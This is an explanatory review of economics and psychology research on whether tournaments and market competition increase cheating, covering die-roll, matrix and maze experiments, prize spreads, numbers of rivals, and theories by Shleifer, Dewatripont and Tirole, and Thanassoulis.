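# Competition intensity and cheating in tournament experiments

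## What a tournament is and how cheating in one is measured

Experiments on cheating in tournaments test whether people behave less honestly when their pay depends on beating someone else. Economists and psychologists run most of them, in university laboratories or online, and the design varies little. Participants do a short task, report their own result and are paid for it. Some compete for a prize, while a comparison group earns a set amount for each unit they report. If the competitors overstate their results more, this is evidence that something about the competitive scheme caused the difference. The question matters wherever rank decides rewards, as in promotions, research funding and professional sport. Researchers have recently begun to run similar experiments on the race to build advanced AI.

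A tournament, or contest, pays people by how they rank against others, not by their absolute performance. A monthly bonus for the salesperson who sells the most is a tournament. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economics literature, add that contestants cannot recover their effort, whether or not they win. A rejected grant applicant, for example, does not get back the weeks spent on the application. In a winner-take-all tournament, the top performer gets the whole prize and everyone else gets nothing, as when many people apply for a job and the employer hires one.

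Experiments usually compare a tournament with a piece rate, which pays a fixed amount for each unit of reported output, whatever others do. A farm uses one when it pays pickers by the crate. The prize spread is the gap between what the winner and the loser receive. If two colleagues earn $50,000 and one wins a promotion to $60,000, the spread is $10,000. Competition intensity is how strongly pay depends on beating others. An organiser can change it by changing the number of rivals, the number of prizes or the spread.

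Misreporting is cheating by overstating one's own result, as when a salesman books a sale that the customer has not agreed to. Sabotage is damaging a rival's result to rank higher. Chowdhury and Gürtler's examples include Microsoft, which graded employees against one another in the 2000s. An engineer there described colleagues undermining each other's work, partly by withholding information that would have helped a rival rank higher.

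### What a lie is worth

The gain from cheating in a tournament comes down to a short sum:

net gain = (rise in the chance of winning × prize spread) − expected penalty − reluctance to lie

In the contest model of Wu and Bayer (2025), *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, the expected penalty is the chance of an audit times the fine. A person's reluctance to lie is the smallest sum of money that would persuade them to do it. The gain from lying is easy to calculate in the experiment of Dato, Feess and Nieken (2024), *Lying in competitive environments*. The winner got £1.20 and the loser £0.20, and a false report raised the chance of winning by exactly 50 percentage points, so the lie was worth 50p. With no audits, a person who cares only about money and conscience lies if their reluctance is less than 50p.

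In a tournament with a $10 prize and nothing for the loser, a lie that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80% is worth $3 on average. Under a piece rate of $0.50, a worker who claims two units she never produced gains $1. Because the tournament lie pays three times as much, the money alone could explain more lying in the tournament, even if rivalry had no effect. If there is also a one-in-ten chance of an audit with a $15 fine, the expected penalty is $1.50. This halves the value of the tournament lie and turns the piece-rate lie into an expected loss of $0.50.

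The last term is large. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants who could lie for money without any risk of being caught. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and the pattern held even when the stakes were 500 times higher. New experiments by the same economists suggest that people want both to be honest and to look honest. None of the 90 studies tied a person's pay to what others reported, so the results only describe honesty without competition.

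Adding rivals can reduce a weak player's gain from lying. Suppose the player's honest score would beat any single opponent 46% of the time and the inflated score 63% of the time. Against one opponent, with the same $10 prize, the lie is worth $1.70. In a group of six, the player has to beat all five opponents at once. If the opponents are independent, the chance of winning is each percentage raised to the fifth power, or roughly 2% with the honest score and 10% with the inflated one. The lie is then worth about $0.80, less than the $1 from two invented units at the piece rate.

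For a strong player, by contrast, a lie can be worth more when there are more opponents. If the honest score beats a given opponent 80% of the time and the inflated one 90%, the lie is worth $1 against one opponent. Against five, it raises the chance of winning from about 33% to 59% and is worth $2.60. An organiser can also increase the prize as the field grows, which raises the value of a lie for every player.

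Research on honest effort has reached a similar conclusion. *The shape of luck and competition in tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2019) proves that extra rivals can raise, lower or not change a contestant's effort, depending on how luck is distributed. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) studied 755 programming contests that assigned entrants at random, and found that added contestants lowered most participants' performance but raised that of the most skilled. Neither paper measured cheating, but both concern the same quantity, the payoff from a slightly better result.

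*Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* points out that the return to cheating also depends on whether rivals cheat, so the same rules can support more than one stable outcome. In Wu and Bayer's model, the advantage of cheating shrinks as the other side becomes more likely to cheat. Dato and colleagues avoided this dependence with a design in which the 50-point rise is the same whatever the opponent reports.

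### How researchers detect a lie

The simplest method detects cheating in a group without identifying who cheated. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and type in the first number. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged extra rolls to "check" the die, so that nobody could tell from the die on the desk whether a student had lied. If everyone were honest, each number would make up about a sixth of the reports, so a surplus of fives or a shortage of sixes is a sign of lying.

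Dato and colleagues used a two-outcome version in which a die roll of 5 or 6 counts as high, so honest players report high about a third of the time. If half of a group reports high, the excess over that third is one-sixth of the group. Two-thirds of the group should have rolled low, so about a quarter of those with a low roll lied.

That estimate assumes that nobody lies to get less money and that the dice fell as expected. Abeler and colleagues insist that, without further assumptions, such data show how much more money people could have claimed, but not how many people lied. No individual report is evidence against the person who made it, since some people did roll a five. The method also needs large samples to distinguish lying from chance. Its advantage is that participants can see that nobody can tell whether they individually lied. When Abeler and colleagues had a computer make the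 draw and record the true result, people overreported significantly less, so collecting better evidence can change the behaviour under study.

Researchers can use number puzzles to measure how much each person cheats. In the matrix task, participants get a sheet of about 20 small grids and a few minutes to find, in each grid, two numbers that add up to exactly 10, such as 4.81 and 5.19. They then report how many grids they solved, and it appears to them that nobody will check. In *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty* (Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014), participants dropped their worksheets into a box that stayed shut until everyone had left. The researchers then marked the sheets, matched them to the reports by an identity number and counted the difference between the reported and actual scores as dishonesty.

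Honest arithmetic errors can look like cheating in this task. Heyman, Vankrunkelsven and colleagues (2020), in *When Cheating is an Honest Mistake*, ran it with two groups of students and secretly linked each worksheet to its report with invisible ink. One group saw the correct solutions on a screen before reporting, and the other did not. Both could lie equally easily. Of the students who did not see the solutions, 40% overreported, compared with 16% of those who did. Most of the difference came from students who had circled a wrong pair, such as two numbers adding up to 10.10, and believed it was right. So a gap between the worksheet and the report shows that a person's claim was false, but often doesn't show that the person knew it. This matters less when comparing tournaments with piece rates, because honest errors occur under both, but it would be a serious problem if competitors hurried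 more and so made more errors. Faravelli and colleagues checked for this by treating small overstatements as mistakes, and Heyman and colleagues acknowledge that the results held when they did.

Hidden logging is the closest method to observing cheating directly. In *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?*, Schwieren and Weichselbaumer (2007) had students in Barcelona solve computer mazes for half an hour and write down how many they had finished. A monitoring program took a screenshot at every mouse click. An assistant could use the screenshots to establish how many mazes each student had actually solved, and whether the student had used a forbidden "Auto-Solve" button or switched to an easier level. The researchers ignored overstatements of a single maze because these could have been mistakes. Such a log links specific acts to a specific person but does not reveal the motive,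 and it works only as long as participants do not suspect it. The researchers did not tell the students about the program, and defended this as normal laboratory practice.

### Reading a difference between two groups

Random assignment means that a lottery decides who competes. With enough people, the two groups then contain about the same share of honest ones, so a difference in cheating must come from the scheme or from chance. If people choose for themselves, the less honest may gather in one group, which is called a selection effect. This happened in three experiments in *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* (Houdek, Bahník and colleagues, 2021), where people who chose a task that allowed lying for money reported higher scores.

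In the maze experiment, 12 of the 32 people in the piece-rate group cheated in some way (37.5%), compared with 14 of the 33 in the tournament group (42.4%). The p-value was 0.685, which means that if the payment scheme made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide in about 69% of repeated experiments. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when that figure is below 5%. With groups this small, the gap would have to be roughly 24 percentage points to be significant, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with a fairly large one.

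Researchers often measure the size of a difference, which a p-value does not show, with Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of how widely individuals differ. If tournament players overstate by 3 puzzles on average and piece-rate players by 2, and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.25 the two groups overlap heavily. A randomly chosen tournament player would overstate more than a randomly chosen piece-rate player about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

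### Lying, breaking a rule and taking a permitted risk

Studies of "bad behaviour under competition" often treat different acts as one. The maze experiment separates lying from breaking a rule. A student who solved 20 mazes and wrote down 25 lied, while one who pressed Auto-Solve broke a rule, even if the number on the form matched the number of completed mazes on the screen. Sabotage harms a rival and may or may not break a rule. A food company that advertises an unwelcome ingredient in a competitor's soup damages a rival without necessarily breaking any rule. Chowdhury and Gürtler contrast this with the claim that the boxer Sonny Liston, in a title fight against Muhammad Ali, had an irritant on his gloves that stung Ali's eyes, which would be both sabotage and cheating.

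Taking a permitted risk involves no lie or breach, so the calculation for cheating, which includes a possible fine and a reluctance to lie, does not apply. For example, an ice hockey coach who is a goal down in the last minute may replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker. The team is then more likely to concede than to score, but it was losing anyway. A weak position can also discourage cheating but encourage risk-taking. The weak player among six had little to gain from a modest lie, whereas tournament experiments reviewed by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, often show that people take bigger risks when their chance of winning is low.

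Their own experiment belongs under permitted risk. In each round, paired participants chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development of a technology. Unsafe was faster but added to the player's risk of a setback. The rules allowed both choices, so a participant who picked Unsafe deceived nobody, and the choice does not measure whether the same person would falsify a safety report. Outside a laboratory, a legal gamble with a dangerous technology could still do more damage than many lies.

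## The economic argument that competition erodes ethical conduct

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition can spread bad business conduct, which critics usually blame on greed, even among owners who dislike it. In his argument, one firm lowers its costs through a practice that most people condemn, then cuts its price. Its rivals have to match the price to keep their customers, so their profits fall, and some that refuse to copy the practice go out of business. Others could still afford to refuse but become less willing to as their owners' incomes fall, because Shleifer assumes that ethical conduct is a normal good, one that people buy more of when their income rises and less of when it falls.

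Suppose several workshops make the same shoe and each sells 10,000 pairs a year. A pair costs $9 to make with adult workers and $8 with children. One owner employs only adults. As her rivals hire children and cut their prices, she has to lower hers to keep her sales.

| Price per pair | Her income with adults | Her income with children | Share she gives up by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $30,000 | $40,000 | 25% |
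| $10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| $9 | $0 | $10,000 | 100% |
| $8.50 | −$5,000 | $5,000 | more than all of it |

Refusing costs her $10,000 a year at every price, but as the price falls, that sum becomes a larger share of what she could earn. She may therefore give in at $10 without becoming greedier. At $8.50, a workshop that employs adults loses money and eventually closes, so her principles hardly matter. Shleifer's argument thus combines an income effect on owners who can still afford to refuse with a survival effect on those who cannot.

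By the same reasoning, competition can also promote ethical conduct. Shleifer builds on Gary Becker's 1957 study of discrimination, in which prejudiced employers pay higher wages than they need to. Discrimination raises their costs, so competition drives it out. The effect of competition therefore depends on whether the unethical practice lowers costs.

### Shleifer's five examples

Child labour also spreads through competition between families. If one family gains an advantage in food or status over its neighbours by sending its children to work, the neighbours come under pressure to do the same.

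Whether competition spreads corruption depends largely on who loses from the bribe. An importer who pays a customs officer $300 to overlook a $1,000 tariff saves $700 and can undercut honest importers. Both parties to the bribe gain, so neither reports it. An official who demands $300 for a permit that the firm is entitled to raises the firm's costs, which gives the firm a reason to complain. Competition for customers should therefore spread tariff bribes but not permit bribes. Permit bribes are nevertheless common, and Shleifer's explanation is that senior officials in some countries auction government posts. Honest candidates cannot afford to bid, because only someone who plans to collect bribes can earn back the price of the job. This auction is the closest of his cases to a winner-take-all tournament.

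His account of executive pay is based on the cost of raising money. Some managers are good at talking up a company's share price. While the price is too high, shareholders can sell at a profit, or the company can use its shares to buy other firms. Companies therefore compete for these managers and bid up their pay, even if the managers add nothing to profits. Manipulating earnings reports also makes it cheaper to raise money. A company that reports faster growth can issue shares on better terms and attract staff with share options, while an honest rival with a lower share price may be taken over.

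Universities are the exception among the five examples, because their commercial activities raise revenue instead of cutting costs. They use the money from sports programmes, research for companies and online courses to compete for staff and students. Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, had warned that these activities could undermine admissions standards and the open publication of research.

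These cases make the mechanism plausible, but Shleifer does not measure whether any of the practices is more common where competition is stronger. Some of his evidence could also be explained by greed. He cites research showing that companies inflate earnings just before making acquisitions, as his argument implies, but also just before their executives cash in their own share options. He also does not claim that every practice on the list does harm. A child kept out of a factory may go hungry, and a bribe may get a small business past an unreasonable rule.

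### The long run

Shleifer considers three remedies and expects little from any of them. Customers might eventually pay more for shoes made without child labour, but a subcontractor who waits for that will probably go out of business first. Moral pressure works best on organisations with money to spare, such as Nike, which profits from its brand, or a university with a large endowment. Governments can ban a practice, but many enforce their bans poorly.

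Shleifer still expects competition to make conduct more ethical in the long run. He argues that competition leads firms to innovate, which makes societies richer, and that richer people will pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through taxes that fund enforcement. Growth may also change what people consider ethical. He cites work by the economist Benjamin Friedman, which found that tribal loyalties give way to values of cooperation and inclusion as societies grow richer.

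His pessimism about the short run and his optimism about the long run both rest on the premise that people buy more ethics when they have more money. He does not estimate which effect is larger. The shoe example suggests that the two effects may work against each other even in the short run. When the price falls from $12 to $9, the owner loses $30,000 and her customers save $30,000. If customers also treat ethics as a normal good, they might spend some of the saving on more ethically made shoes.

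Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, found some support for the argument that competition erodes ethical conduct. In their laboratory market, six sellers offered five buyers a product worth 50 points to each buyer. One version cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander, while a harmless version cost the seller 10 points. Selfish traders would exchange only the harmful version, yet about 45% of the products sold were harmless. When the experimenters added sellers, prices fell, but the share of harmless products rose slightly. They suggest that buyers who kept more money became more willing to protect the bystander. The design could not test competition for survival, however, because a seller who sold nothing still received 100 points.

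Experiments that vary buyers' incomes have produced conflicting results. In *The causal effect of income on market social responsibility*, Bartling, Valero and Weber (2025) ran three experiments and found that higher income led people to buy more responsible products and at least slightly raised the share of such products in their purchases. Richer buyers also bought more in total, which can increase the overall harm. In *Income Effects on Fairness in Markets*, Friedrichsen gave some buyers five times as much income as others and found that the rich paid no more than the poor for products that benefited a worker. These experiments studied only buyers, so they did not test Shleifer's short-run argument, which assumes that owners become less scrupulous as their profits fall.

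### When competition makes no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, prove that under certain conditions the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically a firm behaves. A scrupulous firm loses more customers when customers can switch easily, but stronger competition also reduces the profit on each customer, so losing one costs the firm less. Under these conditions the two effects cancel exactly.

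The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The supplier is a consequentialist, which here means that it cares about harm in proportion to the amount it sells. Two tons of pollution trouble it twice as much as one.
- The supplier can change its price freely.
- The cost of behaving better rises in proportion to output.

Now let the supplier behave slightly better and adjust its price just enough to keep the same number of customers. It has reached its preferred level of ethics, *a*, when

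α × W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

On the left, W′(a) is the benefit to society, per unit sold, of behaving slightly better, and α is the weight the supplier gives this benefit relative to profit. On the right, c′(a) is the extra production cost per unit, and φ′(a) is the price cut that keeps customers from leaving. The price cut is positive if customers prefer bad conduct, as when a patient wants an opioid that the doctor should refuse, and negative if they will pay extra for good conduct. Both sides are per unit sold, so the quantity cancels out. Since rivals affect the supplier only through the quantity it can sell at a given price, the condition doesn't depend on them either.

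In the shoe example, suppose the owner values keeping children out of the workshop at $1.50 a pair. Employing adults costs $1 more a pair, so she refuses to hire children. She makes the same choice whether the price is $12 or $10, and whether she sells 10,000 pairs or 1,000. In Shleifer's account, the owner might hire children at $10 because she is poorer. Dewatripont and Tirole's model excludes this possibility because its owner trades a dollar of profit against the same amount of harm at any income. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the psychological question of whether people's scruples weaken as they earn less.

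The result fails if prices are fixed. A doctor whose fee is set by the government cannot offer a discount to make up for refusing a prescription. If patients want the drug, stronger competition leads to more prescribing, and a higher fee increases it further because each patient brings in more money. But if customers prefer ethical suppliers, competition at a fixed price improves conduct.

It can also fail for a supplier who objects to the act itself, however many people it affects. Her objection is equally strong for 10 sales and 10,000, so competition that increases her sales makes misconduct more tempting. If new firms leave her with a smaller share of a fixed number of customers, misconduct becomes less tempting.

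Highly ethical suppliers and non-profits are an exception for a different reason: they have little or no profit margin to give up. At a price of $8.50, the owner still thinks keeping children out is worth the extra dollar, but she loses 50 cents on every pair. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when customers prefer unethical conduct and competition becomes extremely intense, every supplier's behaviour approaches that of the least ethical profit-making firm. A single profit-making entrant can have this effect on a market that previously contained only non-profits. The better suppliers' scruples then no longer influence the outcome, although the values of customers, workers and investors still do. Dewatripont and Tirole would rather shield such suppliers from profit-making rivals than weaken competition in general. They cite research by Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock, which is evidence of changed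 priorities but not of misconduct: non-profit hospitals facing more competition from profit-making ones tied managers' pay and dismissals more closely to financial results.

Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, argue that this exception largely restores Shleifer's conclusion, since real firms have to break even. They work through a case with one virtuous firm, one indifferent firm and customers who value ethics. The indifferent firm chooses an ethical level of 1, the level customers will pay for. With comfortable margins, the virtuous firm chooses 1.75. As the two products become closer substitutes, the virtuous firm's level falls to 1.57, then 1.34, then 1.11. They add that a result about the effect of competition cannot show that markets produce enough ethical conduct.

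The proof also assumes that customers can see how each firm behaves, but firms usually hide misconduct. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, suppose instead that customers know only the average conduct of an industry. If people would pay $2 more for shoes made without child labour, a monopolist that reforms can charge the full $2. If one firm among ten reforms, the average improves by only a tenth as much, so the firm can charge only 20 cents more a pair and the rest of the benefit goes to its rivals. Conduct therefore worsens as the number of firms grows. If customers prefer bad conduct, it improves instead, because each firm gains less from giving customers what they want.

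### Few large firms or many small ones

*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) models hidden misconduct in financial markets. Scandals have occurred both in markets with many firms and in markets with few. British firms mis-sold payment protection insurance in a market with 6,619 active firms, while between 7 and 18 banks set LIBOR, the interest-rate benchmark that some of them manipulated. In the model, firms first set prices and customers choose among them. Each firm then secretly decides how much extra to take from each customer. The more a firm takes, the more likely it is that a regulator will then catch it and confiscate part of its profit.

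If a new rival takes some of a firm's customers but prices stay the same, the firm's conduct does not change, because its gain from misconduct, its owner's guilt and its expected fine all shrink together. This contradicts Shleifer, whose argument implies that the owner would act less ethically as income falls. Thanassoulis also questions the premise that wealthier people are more ethical.

Lower profit margins encourage cheating because they leave a firm with less to lose. Suppose a firm can fraudulently take an extra $1 from each customer at a 10% risk of losing all its profit. If it honestly earns $20 per customer, the expected loss is $2.10, so the fraud is unprofitable. If it honestly earns $5, the expected loss is only 60 cents, so the fraud is profitable. In the model, as long as firms are cheating at all, each $1 fall in the margin leads them to take another 50 cents from each customer.

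New rivals can lower or raise margins, depending on the market. In what Thanassoulis calls a mass market, such as financial advice, firms respond to entry by cutting prices. In a niche market, such as credit cards, they may give up on customers who shop around and charge loyal ones more. So entry increases misconduct in mass markets and reduces it in niche ones.

The type of misconduct also matters. Drawing on brain-imaging research, Thanassoulis separates dilemmas that people reason through from those that provoke an immediate emotional response. He guesses that selling unsuitable products belongs to the reasoned type and money laundering to the emotional type. Emotional revulsion works like a fixed cost that does not depend on how many customers are harmed. An owner who would need $50,000 to overcome this revulsion might launder money at a large bank that could make $200,000 from it, but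 would not at a small firm that could make $4,000.

| Misconduct and market | A few large firms | Many small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned, mass market | Clean | Misconduct |
| Reasoned, niche market | Misconduct | Clean |
| Emotional, mass market | Clean | Clean |
| Emotional, niche market | Misconduct | Clean |

For emotional dilemmas, a market with a moderate number of firms can settle into either honesty or widespread misconduct. The misconduct in the table does not occur in any market if enough customers expect to be cheated and the harm is severe, because those customers distrust low prices.

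### A market price and a tournament prize

All three theories concern firms that set prices, and a tournament has no price to set. In the $10 contest where a lie raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80%, a player who stays honest against an honest rival expects $5 and gives up $3. If the rival lies, the player expects $2 from honesty and $5 from lying, so honesty still costs $3, but the most the player can expect has fallen from $8 to $5. Shleifer's income effect could therefore operate in a tournament too. However, a few dollars hardly change anyone's wealth. Losing participants also do not go bankrupt, so a laboratory tournament that finds no extra cheating would not be evidence against his argument about survival.

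The prize also stays the same when everyone cheats. If every workshop hires children, price competition passes the saving to customers, whereas two contestants who lie equally well each again have a 50% chance of the same $10, and the organiser has two false reports. A tournament therefore resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's market with fixed prices, since contestants cannot offer a discount and can compete only on their results. If luck matters less, a small lie changes the ranking more often, so the temptation to lie grows and no falling profit margin offsets it. Dewatripont and Tirole's result is thus a poor reason to expect honesty in tournaments.

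Researchers could test Shleifer's income effect by giving sellers different incomes while keeping the gain from misconduct the same; he would expect the poorer sellers to behave worse. In the field, misconduct that cuts costs should increase most among firms close to breaking even and least among those with a strong brand. An experiment could test Dewatripont and Tirole's theory by adding sellers to one market with flexible prices and another with fixed prices. Conduct should change only in the market with fixed prices, and the direction should depend on what buyers want. Bartling and Weber found little change in conduct when prices were flexible, which fits the first part of this prediction.

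To test Thanassoulis's theory, researchers must check what happens to margins when new firms enter. He cites studies in which competition was associated with more fake online reviews, more tax avoidance in China and laxer vehicle testing, as he would expect in mass markets. Other studies found that industrial pollution and earnings manipulation peaked at intermediate levels of competition, as he predicts for emotional dilemmas in mass markets. He argues that pollution provokes an emotional response because it threatens people's health, but he doesn't explain why earnings manipulation would provoke one. For a convincing test, researchers would have to classify misconduct as emotional or not before looking at the results.

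A tournament experiment can also reveal the desire to beat a rival, a motive that all three theories leave out. The owners in these theories care about money and, to varying degrees, about harm. If people lie more against a rival when the financial gain from lying is the same, neither falling prices nor the threat of bankruptcy can explain the increase.

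## How the number of rivals and the size of the prize change cheating

Some economists have found clearly more cheating in tournaments than under a piece rate, while others have found no difference. Their tournaments varied in the number of contestants and the number and size of prizes, so differences in how much contestants could gain by lying may explain the conflicting results.

### One winner among six

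In the maze experiment, Schwieren and Weichselbaumer paid students in the piece-rate group €0.30 for each maze they reported. Students in the tournament competed in groups of six. The student who reported the most mazes in each group received €1.80 per maze, and the other five got only the €3 show-up fee that everyone received.

About four in ten students cheated under either scheme, with no significant difference. Most cheats lied about their total, and few used the forbidden buttons. The average overstatement rose from 1.3 mazes to 2.9, with a p-value of 0.07 on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it counts only a change in the expected direction. Students did not solve more mazes in the tournament.

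These averages combine opposite changes in different groups. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer called students weak players if they had solved fewer mazes than the median of 27, and strong players if they had solved more.

| Students who cheated | Piece rate | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players | 4 of 14 (29%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Strong players | 8 of 18 (44%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Women | 5 of 17 (29%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
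| Men | 7 of 15 (47%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

The increase among weak players was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.046) but would not have been on the usual two-sided test. The decrease among strong players was not significant.

Women appear to react to competition much as weak players do, and Schwieren and Weichselbaumer conclude that ability explains the entire difference between women's and men's responses. Women solved 22 mazes on average and men 29, so a large share of the weak players were women. When the researchers allowed strong and weak players to respond differently to the tournament, the gap between women's and men's responses was no longer statistically significant. But the gap shrank by only a fifth to a quarter, from a little over 40 percentage points to a little over 30, which supports a more cautious conclusion. With 65 students, it is hard to separate the effects of gender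 and ability when the two overlap so much.

The measure of ability is also a problem, because it was the number of mazes students solved in the same half hour in which they could cheat. A student who decided early to invent her total had less reason to keep solving mazes, and could have been classed as a "weak player" because she cheated.

### Did weak players have more to gain?

Schwieren and Weichselbaumer suggest that weak players cheated to keep some chance of winning, or to avoid embarrassment. The first explanation can be checked with the formula for the gain from cheating. Reports in the tournament group averaged 28 mazes, with a standard deviation of 7.5. If rivals' reports followed a bell curve with those values, claiming five extra mazes would have been worth roughly the following:

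| Mazes solved | Mazes claimed | Gain under the piece rate | Expected gain in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | €1.50 | €0.20 |
| 27 | 32 | €1.50 | €8 |
| 35 | 40 | €1.50 | €30 |

Strong players had by far the most to gain from cheating in the tournament, yet they cheated less often there than under the piece rate. Weak players needed a much bigger lie. Claiming 30 mazes after solving 20 was worth about €4 in the tournament, compared with €3 under the piece rate. So if students knew how they compared with their rivals, the financial incentives explain the pattern poorly.

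But nobody told them this. A student who had solved 20 mazes and assumed that this was average would have expected to gain about €9 by overstating the score by five mazes. Weak players may therefore have cheated because they did not know how weak they were. Embarrassment could also explain their cheating, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. Only one cheater won a tournament because of cheating.

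Schwieren and Weichselbaumer doubt that the pattern would hold in professional sport, where doping scandals often involve top performers. Elite athletes are closely matched, so a small illicit advantage can decide who wins, while a much weaker athlete would lose even with that advantage.

### Other comparisons with a piece rate

Belot and Schröder (2013), in *Sloppy work, lies and theft*, asked participants to identify euro coins and report how many they had identified. Participants could make mistakes, lie in the report or steal coins, although nobody pointed out these options. In the tournament, four contestants competed for a single prize of €50. The tournament produced more honest output than a piece rate or fixed pay, but also more of what Belot and Schröder call counterproductive behaviour. Across the whole experiment, this behaviour amounted to about 10% of average output and consisted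 almost entirely of mistakes and overreporting, with essentially no theft. Dato and colleagues report that lying, considered separately from mistakes, was also significantly more frequent in the tournament.

Faravelli and colleagues also found more dishonesty in a tournament when they assigned people to it. Two contestants solved number grids, and the winner received $2 per reported grid, compared with $1 under the piece rate. Suppose someone solves eight grids and claims ten. Under the piece rate, the lie earns $2. In the tournament, if the lie raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, it increases expected pay by $6, from $8 to $14.

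Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, added a third payment scheme, a bonus for reaching a fixed target. The economist Michael Jensen had argued that employees learn to lie when they are paid for hitting targets, and that companies should pay in proportion to output instead. To test this, they gave 158 Canadian business and economics students seven one-minute rounds to make words from a set of letters. The piece rate was $0.40 a word. The target group received $3.60 for each round in which they reported at least nine words. In the tournament, the same $3.60 went to those whose reported word counts were at or above the 85th percentile of their session.

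Another participant marked each workbook, and its owner could overrule the marks before reporting a total. The students dropped their unnamed workbooks into a box, but each workbook had a unique set of letters in its final practice round, which let the researchers match it to a report.

| | Piece rate | Target | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| False words claimed per person | 1.52 | 4.34 | 1.58 |
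| People who overclaimed at least once | 33% | 54% | 32% |

Cheating was almost identical under the tournament and the piece rate, and much higher under the target. The students produced about the same number of correct words under all three schemes. Most of the false claims came from people who had overruled a correct mark, so these claims were probably not oversights.

Differences in the value of one extra word can explain this result. A student with eight words could gain $3.60 by inventing a ninth, nine times the 40 cents a false word earned under the piece rate. A student with five words had to invent four to get the same bonus. Consistent with this, the odds of cheating fell by more than three-quarters for each additional word a student was short of the target. In the tournament, students didn't know how many words they would need to win a bonus. If an extra word raised the chance of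 winning by ten percentage points, it was worth 36 cents, slightly less than under the piece rate.

Cadsby and colleagues' second explanation is that lying may have felt worse in the tournament, where a false claim took a bonus from a fellow student, than under the target scheme, where it took money from the researchers. The experiment changed both the certainty of the reward and the victim of the lie, so it cannot show which mattered. They also ran each scheme in only one session, so anything unusual about a session would look like an effect of the pay scheme.

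Their mathematical model shows why Jensen's argument needed testing. If a big lie feels little worse than a small one, a person paid a piece rate who has begun to cheat may keep claiming more, while a person paid for reaching a target has no financial reason to claim more than the target requires. One student in the piece-rate group claimed 38 false words, nearly half of that group's total.

### Do rivals and prizes explain the conflict?

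Dato and colleagues suggest that the number of rivals and the size of the prize affect cheating. The students in Barcelona may have seen little to gain from cheating because only one in six could win, whereas Belot and Schröder's experiment had fewer contestants and a large prize.

| Experiment | Contestants | Winner's pay | Cheating compared with a piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faravelli and colleagues | 2 | $2 per grid | Higher |
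| Belot and Schröder | 4 | €50 | Higher |
| Schwieren and Weichselbaumer | 6 | €1.80 per maze | No significant difference |
| Cadsby and colleagues | 50, of whom about the top 15% win | $3.60 per round | No significant difference |

Cheating increased in the two experiments with the fewest contestants, which supports part of the suggestion, but the size of the prize does not fit it. A student in Barcelona who won by reporting 28 mazes, the tournament average, received €50.40. Most winners probably reported more, so the prize was at least as large as Belot and Schröder's.

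The number of rivals doesn't make enough difference by itself either. A student who solved 27 mazes and claimed 32 could expect to gain about €8 against five rivals. If the chance of beating each rival were the same, that lie would have been worth about €12 in a tournament with three rivals and a flat prize of €50. Both gains are several times the €1.50 available under the piece rate, so a person who thought only about money would have cheated more in both tournaments.

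Sample size is a simpler explanation for the maze result, because the experiment was so small that it may have missed an effect as large as the one Belot and Schröder detected. The word experiment is different because participants plausibly gained no more from lying in the tournament than under the piece rate.

None of the four experiments varied the number of rivals while keeping everything else the same. They also differed from one another in the task, the country and how the researchers detected lies, and any of these differences could produce the pattern in the table.

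### A wider gap between winner and loser

Experiments that change one feature of a tournament give better evidence. In *Honesty in tournaments*, Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2014) had pairs of people compete by reporting a private die roll, and varied only the prize spread. The prizes were 5 and 0, 4 and 1, or 3 and 2, according to Leadbetter's doctoral thesis, *Doping in Sport* (2020), so the total was always 5 while the spread was 5, 3 or 1.

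Suppose a player rolls the third-lowest of six possible results and reports the highest. This raises the chance of winning against an honest opponent from about 42% to 92%, if ties are settled at random. The lie increases the player's expected payoff by 2.50 with the widest prize spread, 1.50 with the middle one and 0.50 with the narrowest. Conrads and colleagues found that people were more honest when the spread was small, as the calculation implies. Differences in skill or effort cannot explain this finding, because the honest result depended only on the roll. The finding does not show whether any of these tournaments produced more lying than a piece rate would have.

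### One prize or several

Cutting the number of prizes makes a tournament more competitive but can reduce cheating. In *Cheating to win*, Cartwright and Menezes (2014) built a model that predicts most misreporting at moderate levels of competition and little when competition is weak or intense. Their experiment supported this prediction. As Leadbetter describes it, they compared groups with no performance bonus to groups of 15 in which either the top six or only the top two won a prize, and cheating was highest with six prizes.

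With no bonus, a lie earns nothing. The difference between six prizes and two depends on who is competing. Suppose a lie raises a middling player's chance of beating any one opponent from 50% to 65%, and a strong player's from 85% to 95%. If the opponents are independent, the chance of winning a prize changes as follows:

| | Six prizes among 15 | Two prizes among 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Middling player | 21% → 64% | 0.1% → 2% |
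| Strong player | 99% → almost 100% | 36% → 85% |

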